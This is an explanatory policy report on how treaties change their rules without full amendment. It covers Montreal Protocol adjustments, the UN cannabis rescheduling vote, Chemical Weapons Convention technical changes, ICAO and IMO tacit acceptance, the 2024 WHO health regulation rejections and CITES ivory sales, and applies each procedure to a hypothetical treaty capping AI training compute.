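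An exemption of this kind applies to one country, one use and one year. If the parties do not grant another, the limit of zero applies again without another vote. Countries that want to continue must justify a new request while others press them to adopt alternatives. In Quito, the European Union urged alternatives for tomatoes and strawberries, and Argentina agreed to end its use in the short term. The United States remarked that the committee's workload had fallen significantly, which suggests that the exemptions had not become a permanent way to avoid the phase-out.

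These decisions do not necessarily have legal force inside a country, and a US appeals court held in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) that it could not enforce them as law. Between governments, however, they can permit something without changing the general rule. The parties to an AI treaty could authorise one run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in one country and keep the cap at 10^24 for everybody else. Permission to train a model would have a more lasting effect than permission to use methyl bromide, because a field needs fresh gas each season, while a trained model can remain in use after the permission expires.

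### A vote on cannabis

Under the UN's drug treaties, a vote can even bind states that had no part in it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN's main drug policy body, has 53 member states, far fewer than the number of parties to the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. The commission decides which drugs belong in the convention's four schedules, each with its own controls.

On 2 December 2020 the commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV, which carries the convention's strictest controls and includes heroin. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020) records the result and each state's position. If one supporter had voted the other way, the tie would have defeated the proposal. Cannabis had been in Schedule IV for 59 years, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies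 cannabis, yet still considered harmful*.

Under the 1961 convention, such a decision takes effect for each party when it receives the Secretary-General's notice. A party can ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but it cannot opt out. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, which covers drugs such as LSD, allows a partial opt-out. When the commission adds a substance to a schedule, a party can declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying every control, but it must still apply a minimum set. A party that objects to the removal of a substance has no equivalent option.

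The 25 opponents could not opt out, but the change affected them less than that might suggest. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, as the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime noted, so governments still had to control it strictly. Each opponent could still ban medical use at home, but it could no longer cite cannabis's Schedule IV status when criticising other countries' medical programmes.

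The change also took almost two years to reach a vote after the World Health Organization (WHO) sent its recommendations to the UN in January 2019. The commission postponed its decision that March, partly because members including the United States objected, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation Removing Cannabis*. The United States voted in favour in 2020. The commission rejected the five other WHO recommendations on cannabis, as MJBizDaily's *United Nations approves WHO recommendation to reschedule cannabis in historic vote* reported. A simple-majority rule can make a binding change legally easy to adopt, but enough governments still have to support it.

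### Technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely and regulates toxic chemicals that also have peaceful uses. Article XV makes the main text very hard to amend. A majority of all parties must vote for an amendment, none may vote against it, and every party that voted in favour must then ratify it. Changes to the annexes follow a simplified procedure under the same article if they concern only administrative or technical matters.

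Under the simplified procedure, a proposal is approved if the Executive Council, a body of 41 states, recommends adopting it and no party then objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the proposal goes to a conference of all the parties, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. The conference also decides any dispute over whether a change is administrative or technical. Approved changes normally take effect for all parties 180 days after the parties are notified. An objection can therefore delay or defeat a change, but the party that objected is still bound if the change is approved.

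One early change loosened the rules for saxitoxin, a poison that accumulates in shellfish and that laboratories need in tiny amounts to test seafood. Saxitoxin is in Schedule 1, the convention's most tightly controlled group of chemicals. Before one country sent any of it to another, both governments had to give at least 30 days' notice to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. In September 1998 the OPCW brought together ten scientists to discuss how this rule affected their work, according to its *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998).

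The parties then added a paragraph to the verification annex that lifted the 30-day notice period for transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. Governments could instead report these by the time of the transfer. The new rule entered into force on 31 October 1999, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). That document calls it a "change", the convention's term for an alteration made by the simplified procedure.

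Finland timed its new legislation to take effect on the same day. Germany did not prepare an ordinance until 2003. Bundesrat (2003), the German upper house's printed version of the ordinance, describes the new rule as partly simplifying an existing reporting duty. The delay meant only that German companies had to follow the stricter existing rule for longer.

The parties have used the same procedure to tighten controls. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding a group of nerve agents to Schedule 1, and the conference approved the change on 27 November 2019, as the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records. These were Novichoks, the type used to poison a former Russian spy in England in 2018. The Schedule 1 changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW (2020).

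The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is in a schedule. Adding Novichok agents to a schedule, which needed no ratification, increased the duties to declare and inspect them without extending the ban. The Montreal Protocol requires a ratified amendment to add a new chemical. Under the Protocol, a country has no duty to limit a chemical until it is in an annex, so a new entry creates a new obligation.

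### What remains beyond the vote

The three treaties differ in what the parties, or a smaller body acting for them, can change without an amendment.

| Treaty | Who can approve a change | What they can change | What still needs an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | All parties, by consensus or by two-thirds with majorities of both groups | Limits and dates for listed chemicals | The list of chemicals and the voting rule |
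| 1961 drugs convention | 53-member commission, by simple majority | The drugs in each schedule | The controls that go with each schedule |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Executive Council if no party objects, otherwise the conference | Technical and administrative rules in the annexes | The ban on chemical weapons |

The Montreal parties can also adjust the weights used to add different chemicals together. These weights reflect how much damage a tonne of each chemical does to the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment extended this power to figures for warming effect, according to the text published by the Government of Canada. If a chemical's weight is lowered, a party can use more of it for each tonne it gives up of another chemical in the same group. A treaty on AI training would similarly have to settle how to count FLOP. If a technical body could decide that calculations at lower numerical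 precision count for half as much, developers could train larger models while the cap stayed at 10^24.

None of these treaties sets an exact limit on how far a permitted change may go. The Montreal parties cannot remove a chemical from an annex by adjustment, but Article 2(9) sets no maximum for a new percentage. A very large increase would leave the chemical on the list but make the control meaningless. Opponents could argue that such an increase defeats the protocol's stated objective of eliminating these chemicals, but the parties have never had to settle the point. The problem would be harder to ignore in an AI treaty. If the parties could adjust the cap by vote and needed ratification only to abolish it, they could raise it from 10^24 to 10^30 FLOP in a single step. To prevent that, the drafters would need to limit the size of each increase as well as specify the majority.

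## How does silence count as acceptance at ICAO and the IMO?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping. Both change most of their technical rules by tacit acceptance, which counts a government's silence as consent. Governments can opt out of these changes, but not out of an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. Amendments to the World Health Organization's health regulations work in a similar way, and governments have a right to reject them.

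### How ICAO changes a standard

ICAO operates under the Chicago Convention of 1944. In Article 1, governments recognise that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, so an airliner crossing five countries could be subject to five sets of rules. To avoid this, governments undertake in Article 37 to make their rules as uniform as practicable, and they authorise ICAO to adopt international standards. The standards are in annexes to the convention, such as Annex 1, which covers pilot licences.

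Under Article 90, two-thirds of ICAO's Council must vote for a new standard or an amendment. The Council has 36 of ICAO's 193 members, according to the website that hosts ICAO's *Frequently asked questions*, so 24 votes are enough. The Council then sends the change to every member state. It becomes effective after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all members (97 governments) register their disapproval. A state outside the Council has no vote on adoption and can stop the change only if 96 others also object.

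Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard without anyone's permission. If a government finds compliance impracticable, or considers different rules necessary, it must notify ICAO of how its rules differ from the standard. A state that does not bring its rules into line with an amendment has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to tell the Council, which informs the other members. The freedom to depart from standards probably explains why governments tolerate a procedure in which 24 of them can set a rule for 193.

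A state that departs from a standard may still face consequences abroad. Under Article 33, quoted in a legal letter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), states must recognise one another's pilot licences if the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards". Lowering a standard therefore lowers both the minimum that a state should require of its own pilots and the maximum that it can demand before recognising a foreign pilot's licence.

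### Raising the pilot age limit from 60 to 65

In 1959 the United States barred pilots from flying airliners after their sixtieth birthday. ICAO recommended the same limit in 1963 and later made it a standard for captains, which applied from 1978 (Cornell, Baker and Li, 2007, *Age-60 Rule*). By 2005, 83% of the 112 governments that answered a letter from ICAO thought a limit above 60 would be appropriate (Gilbert, *ICAO Approves Pilots Over Age 60*).

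In March 2006, the ICAO Council voted to let captains fly international airline services until the age of 65, provided that another pilot in the crew was under 60. The change took effect about eight months later, on 23 November. Evidence on the safety of older airline pilots was thin, and one widely cited Japanese study covered only 159 pilots aged 60 to 63. The Council agreed to revisit the new standard in 2013, according to Cornell and colleagues.

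The new standard forbade states to let captains fly past 65, but a country could keep its limit of 60 for its own airlines. Gilbert reported that such a country had to notify ICAO that its rule was stricter. In December 2006 the United States, France, Pakistan and Colombia were keeping the old limit, according to AIN's *New ICAO retirement age fuels debate about US rule* (2006).

None of these countries could go on applying the old limit to foreign captains. Before the change, the United States had admitted foreign co-pilots over 60 but not captains. On 11 December 2006 the FAA confirmed that it would admit captains up to 65 if they met ICAO's conditions. A foreign airline's 62-year-old captain could then fly to New York, while American airlines still had to stop their own captains from flying when they turned 60. Twelve senators urged the FAA to adopt the ICAO standard, warning in a letter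 quoted by AIN that the unequal treatment "will not sit well with the American people".

An FAA advisory committee could not agree on whether to adopt the ICAO limit. One group wanted to adopt it at once, and the other objected that ICAO had changed the standard without assessing the risk to flight safety. In January 2007 the FAA said it would propose a limit of 65, but it planned to take public comments for at least 18 months after publishing the proposal. Congress acted sooner and raised the limit by statute on 13 December 2007. The United States had kept its stricter rule for just under 13 months after the international change. Most of the more than 5,000 people and groups who commented to the committee also favoured 65, so ICAO's decision was not the only pressure on the United States to change its rule.

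The Council loosened the rules again in 2014, when it removed the requirement to pair an older captain with a pilot under 60. Congress had written the same pairing rule into the 2007 statute, but provided that it would lapse on the day ICAO dropped its own, as the Federal Register's *Pilot Age Limit Crew Pairing Requirement* (2014) explains. The Council voted on 3 March, and the American rule ended on 13 November, when the ICAO amendment took effect, according to the FAA's *Effect of the amendment to Standard 2.1.10 in Annex 1* (2014). Congress did not have to vote again, because it had in effect agreed in 2007 to follow ICAO's change without knowing when or why it would come.

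Governments have since discussed going beyond 65. The international federation of airline pilots' associations objected to a proposal that would have raised the limit before anyone had collected data on whether doing so was safe, according to Flying's *What Different Nations Are Saying About Raising Pilot Retirement Age*. ICAO still lists 65 as the limit for crews of two or more.

### New Zealand's more permissive rule

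New Zealand, by contrast, did not apply ICAO's age limit and filed a difference to say so. A New Zealand lawyer asked the FAA whether this notice would allow older captains to fly into the United States. The FAA replied that filing a difference "serves the purpose of notification only". Captains of foreign airlines still had to meet the ICAO age limit in American territorial airspace, except when an emergency forced them to enter it. The FAA did not apply the limit to foreign aircraft over the high seas, even where American controllers directed traffic.

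The notice therefore allowed New Zealand to license older captains but did not oblige other countries to admit them. Pilots over 65 may normally fly between New Zealand and Australia under an agreement between the two countries, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand. But the airline may be unable to roster them if the flight plan names a diversion airport in a third country that refuses pilots of that age.

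A notice of differences would have been less useful to the United States in 2006 than it was to New Zealand, because American opponents of the change objected partly to the arrival of older foreign captains, which a notice could not prevent.

### Why the IMO gave up explicit acceptance

The IMO's early conventions required explicit acceptance of amendments, usually by two-thirds of the parties. IMO's *Conventions* explains that once a convention had many parties, amending it normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force had.

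This worked badly for SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. The 1960 version entered into force in 1965, and governments adopted amendments to it in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. None received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 governments put them all into a new convention, which they then had to ratify. Shipping technology was changing quickly, so a rule could be out of date before it took effect.

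In the early 1970s, governments put tacit acceptance into new conventions, including the 1972 rules on preventing collisions, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships (MARPOL) and the 1974 version of SOLAS. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, because they no longer have to wait for governments that have no objection but are slow to act.

### Article 16 of MARPOL

MARPOL's articles contain the general duties, and its annexes deal with particular kinds of pollution. Annex VI covers air pollution and greenhouse gases. Article 16 sets out the steps for amending an annex. Its full text appears in the *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), acts.co.za's copy of a South African statute.

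1. A party proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the responsible committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by two-thirds of the parties present and voting.
3. The committee sets an objection period of at least ten months. The amendment fails if, within this period, one-third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
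4. If neither group objects, the amendment counts as accepted and enters into force six months later.

The shortest time from adoption to entry into force is therefore 16 months. The committee sets the dates of acceptance and entry into force in its resolution. For one change to Annex V, which covers rubbish from ships, they were 1 February and 1 August 2005. No party objected, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, and the change took effect on schedule.

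A single party can opt out by declaring, before an amendment enters into force, that it does not accept the amendment. It can also declare that the amendment will need its express approval, which suits a government that must consult its parliament first. A party that declines an amendment counts as a non-party only for that amendment and stays bound by the rest of MARPOL.

A ship from a country that has opted out may still have to meet the new rule whenever it calls at a port in a country that has not opted out. Port authorities can inspect foreign ships, and under Article 5(4) of MARPOL the parties must not treat the ships of non-parties more favourably than their own.

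Tacit acceptance is the default for amendments to an annex, but the committee may decide when it adopts an amendment that explicit acceptance will apply instead. Two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, must then declare their acceptance, and the amendment binds only the parties that have accepted it. Changes to the articles and entirely new annexes always require explicit acceptance. The committee's option under Article 16 to require explicit acceptance for an annex amendment received little public attention until October 2025.

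### The fight over the Net-Zero Framework

The Net-Zero Framework is a set of amendments to Annex VI that would make ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes use cleaner fuel and pay for emissions above certain thresholds. These ships cause over 85% of shipping's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the IMO. The payments would go into a new fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft by a vote in April 2025, so it could be considered for adoption at a special session that October. The United States did not attend the April meeting, and many states abstained.

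By October the United States was campaigning against the framework and had threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the special session, some governments proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the framework. Many states supported this, while others insisted on the usual procedure. BIMCO, an international association of shipowners, treats this dispute as crucial to understanding the meeting in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025).

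The proposal could have determined whether the framework took effect, because many governments neither support nor strongly oppose an amendment. Annex VI has 108 parties. Suppose 40 had been ready to accept the framework formally, 30 had been ready to object and 38 had done nothing. Under tacit acceptance, the framework would have bound 78 parties, because 30 objections are fewer than the 36 needed to stop it (assuming the objectors held less than half of the world's tonnage). Under explicit acceptance, it would have bound nobody, because 40 declarations are far fewer than the 72 needed.

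The draft's timetable also depended on tacit acceptance. Ships were to begin their first year of monitoring on 1 January 2028, soon after the 16 months would have ended. Under explicit acceptance, no one would have known when the amendments would take effect, and BIMCO thought some requirements might have become retroactive because their start dates could have passed by then.

Opponents could apparently have made the switch with a simple majority of the member states present and voting. Article 16 requires a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment but specifies none for choosing the acceptance procedure, and IMO committees generally decide by simple majority.

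The committee never voted on it. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and on 17 October 2025 the committee agreed by 57 votes to 49. BIMCO stressed that without a decision there was no precedent. It wanted the IMO to keep tacit acceptance for any revised version, because shipowners need to know when a rule will take effect.

Some governments also questioned whether the framework belonged in Annex VI, arguing that a scheme to collect money went beyond the scope of MARPOL. The IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could put it there if they chose. The dispute over scope also affects acceptance, because Article 16 requires an amendment to relate to the substance of the annex it changes. A new annex containing the same rules would have needed explicit acceptance, but the drafters had written them as a new chapter of Annex VI.

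### The 2026 sessions

The committee discussed the framework again in London from 27 April to 1 May 2026. In a submission that March, the United States had asked the IMO to stop considering it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other oil producers said that any scheme should be based on consensus, while the European Union and others refused to abandon the April 2025 text. Nearly 100 delegations spoke, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026). The committee set up a working group, let governments propose further changes and planned to resume the special session on 4 December, subject to discussion at its next regular meeting.

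Tacit acceptance still worked as usual for the stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic, which the same London meeting adopted and few governments opposed. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reported that they will enter into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months after the vote. The limits had been part of the October 2025 package, and BIMCO had expected governments to separate them from the disputed amendments because they were fairly uncontroversial.

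By September, observers thought that at least two-thirds of states supported central pricing with rewards for early adopters, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). States that supported this approach in a working group would not necessarily vote for a final text, and governments still disagreed about the approach's details. The working group's last meeting ended on 27 November without an agreed text, and some states even objected to formally recognizing a summary of the talks, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

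The special session did not resume on 4 December as planned. On 30 November the IMO extended the committee's regular meeting to include that day, which ruled out an adoption vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The amendments were pending before the special session, so the regular meeting could negotiate over them but not adopt them.

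On 3 December governments were preparing to continue the talks in 2027 under a revised proposal that would reopen the fuel targets and change the two-tier system of payments, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026). The committee still had to decide whether to reconvene the special session in 2027 or take another route, and had to approve its report the next day, according to Blueconomy's *Decarbonizzazione dello shipping, Vanuatu accusa la «mafia del petrolio»* (2026).

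Observers now expect the framework to take effect in 2029 at the earliest, instead of 2027. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, says in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) that substantive changes to the text must circulate for another six months before adoption. Governments would have to adopt the framework by 1 September 2027 for it to enter into force on 1 January 2029. Dominguez would prefer to avoid another divisive vote, since governments will have to write guidelines and set up certification and inspections after adoption.

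Tacit acceptance has made hundreds of routine changes faster, but it also seems to have moved the conflict to an earlier stage. Opponents of the Basel ban could let it pass by consensus in 1995 and then decline to ratify it. If the committee had adopted the Net-Zero Framework, its opponents would have had to gather objections from 36 parties or from parties with half of the world's fleet, or opt out one by one while their ships still faced inspection abroad. This gave them a strong reason to prevent a vote, and a simple majority for adjournment was easier to get.

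### A higher training cap under each procedure

The table applies the two agencies' rules to the example treaty on AI training, where 45 of the 60 parties vote for a higher cap on 1 January 2030. Under ICAO's rules a smaller council would decide, so the first column assumes that two-thirds of that council also vote for the higher cap on that date.

| | ICAO's rules | MARPOL's rules |
|---|---|---|
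| Objections that would stop the higher cap | 31 of the 60 parties | 20 of the 60 parties, or parties with half of an agreed measure of size |
| Usual or shortest objection period | 3 months | 10 months |
| Earliest date for the higher cap | About 1 April 2030 | 1 May 2031 |
| What one opponent can do for itself | Notify that its own rules differ | Declare before entry into force that it does not accept |

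The 15 opponents are too few to block the change by number under either set of rules. MARPOL's tonnage test could help them only if they held a large share of whatever the treaty measured. Drafters of an AI treaty might replace tonnage with each country's share of the world's AI chips. That would help the states with the largest laboratories block a tighter cap, but it would do little for states without laboratories that opposed a higher one.

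If the treaty copied MARPOL's option of explicit acceptance, the opponents could switch to that procedure with 31 votes, including 16 from governments that supported the higher cap. Some of those governments might agree, for instance because they wanted their parliaments to approve the change first. The new cap would then take effect only after 40 acceptances, and it would bind only the parties that had accepted it. Thirty-one votes would also be enough to adjourn the meeting before it voted on the cap.

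Drafters could remove the option and state in the main text which procedure applies to every increase. Governments would then gain less from arguing about procedure at the meeting, but they could still dispute which changes count as an increase. For example, supporters of a method that counts fewer FLOP for the same training run could call it a technical correction and argue that the faster procedure applies. Supporters of the Net-Zero Framework similarly treated a new charge on emissions as an ordinary amendment to an existing annex.

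## What happened when states rejected the 2024 health regulations amendments?

The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to diseases that could cross borders. They had 196 parties in September 2025. The World Health Assembly, WHO's yearly meeting of member states, adopts changes to them. As at the IMO, a party that says nothing is treated as accepting a change, but no number of rejections can stop the change from taking effect for the other parties.

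On 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted a large set of amendments by consensus. Eleven governments later rejected them, including the United States, which had helped write them.

### Rejecting an amendment, or part of one

Under Article 22 of WHO's constitution, once the Director-General gives notice of new regulations, they bind all members except those that reject them or make reservations in time. The health regulations apply the same rule to amendments.

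Any party or the Director-General can propose an amendment. The Director-General must circulate the text at least four months before the Assembly considers it, and must notify the parties if the Assembly adopts it. Under Article 59, the parties then have ten months to reject the amendment or make a reservation, and it enters into force twelve months after the notice. A rejection made after the ten-month deadline has no effect.

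Under Article 61, an amendment does not enter into force for a state that has rejected it. The state does not have to give a reason and can withdraw its rejection at any time. Other parties cannot contest the rejection. A state that accepts an amendment but cannot change its laws in time can file a declaration under Article 59(3), which gives it up to twelve months after the amendment enters into force to change them.

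A government that wants to reject only part of an amendment can make a reservation under Article 62, provided that the reservation is compatible with the purpose of the regulations. The reservation stands unless at least a third of the other parties object within three months. If they do, the Director-General invites the government to consider withdrawing it. If the government refuses, the Assembly can decide by majority vote that the reservation is incompatible with the regulations' purpose. The amendment then enters into force for that state only once it withdraws the reservation, so the other parties cannot force it to accept the whole amendment.

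Getting a third of the parties to object is difficult. When the United States accepted the 2005 regulations, it reserved the right to carry them out in line with its federal system, which would leave some duties to state governments. Only Iran formally objected, according to WHO's records. The European Union's members instead declared that they did not read the reservation as casting doubt on any American obligation.

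### Two timetables for the same amendments

The first amendment to the 2005 regulations loosened the rule on yellow fever vaccination. Governments may require travellers to show a vaccination certificate, which used to expire after ten years. In 2014 the Assembly made certificates valid for life. The change entered into force for all parties on 11 July 2016, so countries could no longer turn away a traveller because the certificate was old, even if they would have preferred to require boosters.

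Governments wanted more extensive changes after COVID-19. The United States started the process, which ran alongside negotiations on a separate Pandemic Agreement, according to Burci (2026) in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. In May 2022 the Assembly could agree only on changes to the amendment procedure. It cut the time states have to reject amendments from 18 months to 10, and the time before amendments enter into force from 24 months to 12.

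The 2022 amendments shortened these periods, but the old, longer ones still applied to the amendments themselves. Four governments rejected the amendments within that time. Iran gave no reason. The Netherlands could not complete its constitutional procedures in time. New Zealand, where a new government had taken office two days earlier, asked for more time to consider. Slovakia's new government objected to the shorter periods themselves because it expected complicated amendments to follow and feared that some would conflict with its constitution.

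The shorter periods took effect for all other parties on 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted the next set of amendments. The Director-General could not notify the parties of the new amendments immediately because the Assembly had asked him to make sure that the texts in six languages matched. Ten parties sent comments, and he gave notice on 19 September 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) set out two timetables.

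| | Parties that accepted the 2022 changes | Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to reject or make a reservation | 19 July 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| Entry into force | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2026 |

### Eleven rejections, mostly for lack of time

Governments had submitted more than 300 proposals, and the Assembly adopted a much smaller set. The 2024 amendments create a new highest level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and require each country to have a national authority that coordinates its work under the regulations. They also give WHO tasks in improving access to medicines and vaccines. Finally, they set up a mechanism to coordinate funding and a committee of the parties to support implementation.

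WHO's consolidated text of the regulations reproduces the notes that governments sent in response to the amendments. As of 10 November 2025, it contained eleven rejections and no withdrawals.

| State | WHO received the rejection in 2025 on | Reason in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 February | Parliament has not yet approved the amendments |
| Israel | 4 July | "The continuation of the current circumstances" |
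| Canada | 8 July | Needs time to finish its treaty procedure |
| Czech Republic | 14 July | Cannot meet constitutional requirements in time |
| Germany | 14 July | Legislation is still in progress |
| Philippines | 15 July | Must first meet domestic legal requirements |
| Austria | 17 July | Parliament has not yet approved the amendments |
| United States | 17 July | None |
| Argentina | 18 July | Legal, institutional and budgetary implications |
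| Italy | 18 July | None |
| Brazil | 19 July | Congress must approve the amendments |

Of the eleven states other than the United States that rejected the amendments, seven cited unfinished domestic procedures in their notes. Six of those seven committed to withdrawing their rejections or working towards it, while the Czech Republic wrote only that it "may" withdraw. Brazil had already begun preparing its agencies to apply the amended rules. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, attributes the eleven rejections mainly to concerns about national sovereignty, but the notes do not support this for most of the states.

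Sovereignty more plausibly explains the other four rejections, though the evidence is thin. Argentina's note is too general to confirm it, Israel's refers only to unnamed circumstances, and Italy's health minister gave WHO no explanation. Israel also kept open the option of withdrawing its rejection later.

Germany's government rejected the amendments even though it supported them. WHO received the rejection on 14 July 2025. Two days later the cabinet adopted a bill to approve the amendments, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The Bundestag, the lower house, has since passed the bill, which still needs the upper house's consent, according to the ministry's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. Under the old 18-month period, Germany would have had until March 2026 to finish approving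 the amendments. The Netherlands did have until then, but it rejected them more than a year earlier because it already expected to miss the deadline.

Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa also had unfinished legislation, but they filed declarations under Article 59(3) instead of rejecting the amendments. The amendments entered into force for these eight states on 19 September 2025, and the states had another year to adjust their laws. France filed a declaration because it needed time to change its domestic rules, while Austria and Brazil filed rejections because they needed parliamentary approval before they could take on the obligations.

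European Union member states split over the amendments. On 26 May, less than eight weeks before the deadline, the Council of the European Union (2025) invited them to accept the amendments without reservations in areas where the Union has common rules. Five member states rejected the amendments, and Hungary complained that the remaining time was too short for its legislative procedure.

Only two parties made reservations. Switzerland accepted the amendments except for the parts on managing misinformation and disinformation, citing freedom of expression. The Holy See, which is not a member of WHO, reserved the right to decide case by case whether to follow the new funding mechanism, and did not agree to refer disputes with WHO to the Assembly. Most parties had until 8 November 2025 to object to these reservations, and those still on the old timetable had until 8 February 2026.

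### The dispute between Washington and WHO

The United States gave no reasons in its note to WHO rejecting the amendments. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained the decision in a joint statement on 18 July 2025, published by the US health department (HHS). They objected that the amendments expanded WHO's authority, were vaguely worded and had been made with too little public input. They also accused WHO of being open to political influence, especially from China. The United States was already leaving WHO, but they warned that the amendments would have become binding anyway, so the government had to reject them by the deadline to keep the old rules.

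Some of the American claims do not match the text. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions, but the amended regulations still define WHO's temporary and standing recommendations as "non-binding advice". The joint statement also said that the amendments would compel countries to adopt digital health documents, but amended Article 35 allows paper ones too. Kennedy and Rubio were more accurate in saying that the amendments promote WHO's role in securing "equitable access" to health products, though whether that is a reason to reject them is a political question.

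WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, regretted the decision and disputed its basis, Cullinan reported in *WHO's Tedros* (2025). He said that member states had proposed and negotiated the amendments to improve cooperation among themselves, and that WHO had never had the power to impose lockdowns. He added that the United States had taken an active part in negotiating them and had joined the consensus. Under President Biden, it had been a vice-chair of the working group that drafted the amendments. But Tedros acknowledged that every member state has the right to decide whether to adopt them.

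### Which rules apply to whom?

The earlier version of the regulations still governs relations between a party that rejected the 2024 amendments and one that accepted them, as it would under the Vienna Convention's default rule. France, for example, cannot require Germany to set up the new national authority, although Germany may choose to.

Because four states had also rejected the 2022 amendments, three versions of the regulations were in force from 19 September 2025. A fourth version could come into force a year later, when the 2024 amendments were due to bind Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia. The table shows the position on 19 September 2026, assuming no state sent WHO a new rejection or a withdrawal after November 2025.

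| Amendments in force | Parties |
|---|---|
| 2014 only | Netherlands |
| 2014 and 2022 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
| 2014 and 2024 | Iran, New Zealand, Slovakia |
| 2014, 2022 and 2024 | The other 182 of the 196, with reservations by Switzerland and the Holy See if these stand |

So far WHO has dealt with the split largely by asking governments to accept both old and new versions of documents. In *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), a letter of 17 November, it invited them to accept vaccination certificates in either format. It also asked them to accept the health declaration that ships present in port, which the amendments renamed, under either name. All parties would use the existing questionnaire for their 2026 reports on implementation, partly because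 some had rejected the amendments and others needed more time. The rejections therefore helped delay this part of the reform even for countries that had accepted it.

Such workarounds are harder to apply to institutions than to paperwork. All parties to the regulations are supposed to belong to the new committee, but a state that rejected the amendments has not accepted the article that creates it. A pandemic emergency could raise a similar problem, since the rejecting states have not agreed to that level of alert. The practical effect may be small, because every pandemic emergency must also qualify as a "public health emergency of international concern", an existing level of alert that all parties recognise.

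### Elections and parliaments during the waiting period

The American rejection shows that joining a consensus does not commit the next government. Donald Trump returned to office between the notice of September 2024 and the deadline of July 2025. Similarly, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the 2022 amendments shortly after changes of government. Not every political rejection followed a change of government, however. Argentina, Israel and Italy rejected the 2024 amendments under the same leaders they had when their delegations let the Assembly adopt the text.

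A shorter rejection period would leave governments less time to change their minds. If it had been four months, it would have ended on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump's inauguration. But even ten months was too short for seven governments that had to complete domestic procedures. A longer period would give parliaments more time, but it would also make an election during that period more likely.

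None of this stopped the amendments from taking effect for the other parties. WHO's record contains notes about the 2024 amendments from 28 parties, including rejections, reservations, declarations and general statements. The other 168 have no notes there, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for all of them except Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, cannot enter into force until enough governments ratify it, as the South Centre notes.

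Suppose the example treaty on AI training used WHO's procedure, and its secretariat gave notice of the higher cap on the day of the vote, 1 January 2030. Parties could reject the change until 1 November, and the new cap of 10^25 FLOP would apply from 1 January 2031 to those that had not. The 15 opponents could reject it, and so could any of the 45 supporters that elected a new government in the meantime. A supporter whose parliament had not finished considering the change by the deadline might have to reject a higher cap that it wanted, and its laboratories would then have to wait while competitors abroad went ahead.

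Even if 50 of the 60 parties rejected the higher cap, it would take effect for the other ten. If those ten included the countries with the largest AI developers, the biggest training runs could go ahead. To prevent this, drafters would have to add a blocking threshold like MARPOL's.

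## What happened when CITES voted to allow ivory sales?

In 1989 the parties to the wildlife trade treaty CITES voted to ban international commercial trade in African elephant ivory. They have since twice let southern African governments sell part of their stockpiles, to Japan in 1999 and to China and Japan in 2008. Both times they restricted who could sell, who could buy and how much ivory could be sold. Researchers still disagree about whether the second sale caused a surge in poaching.

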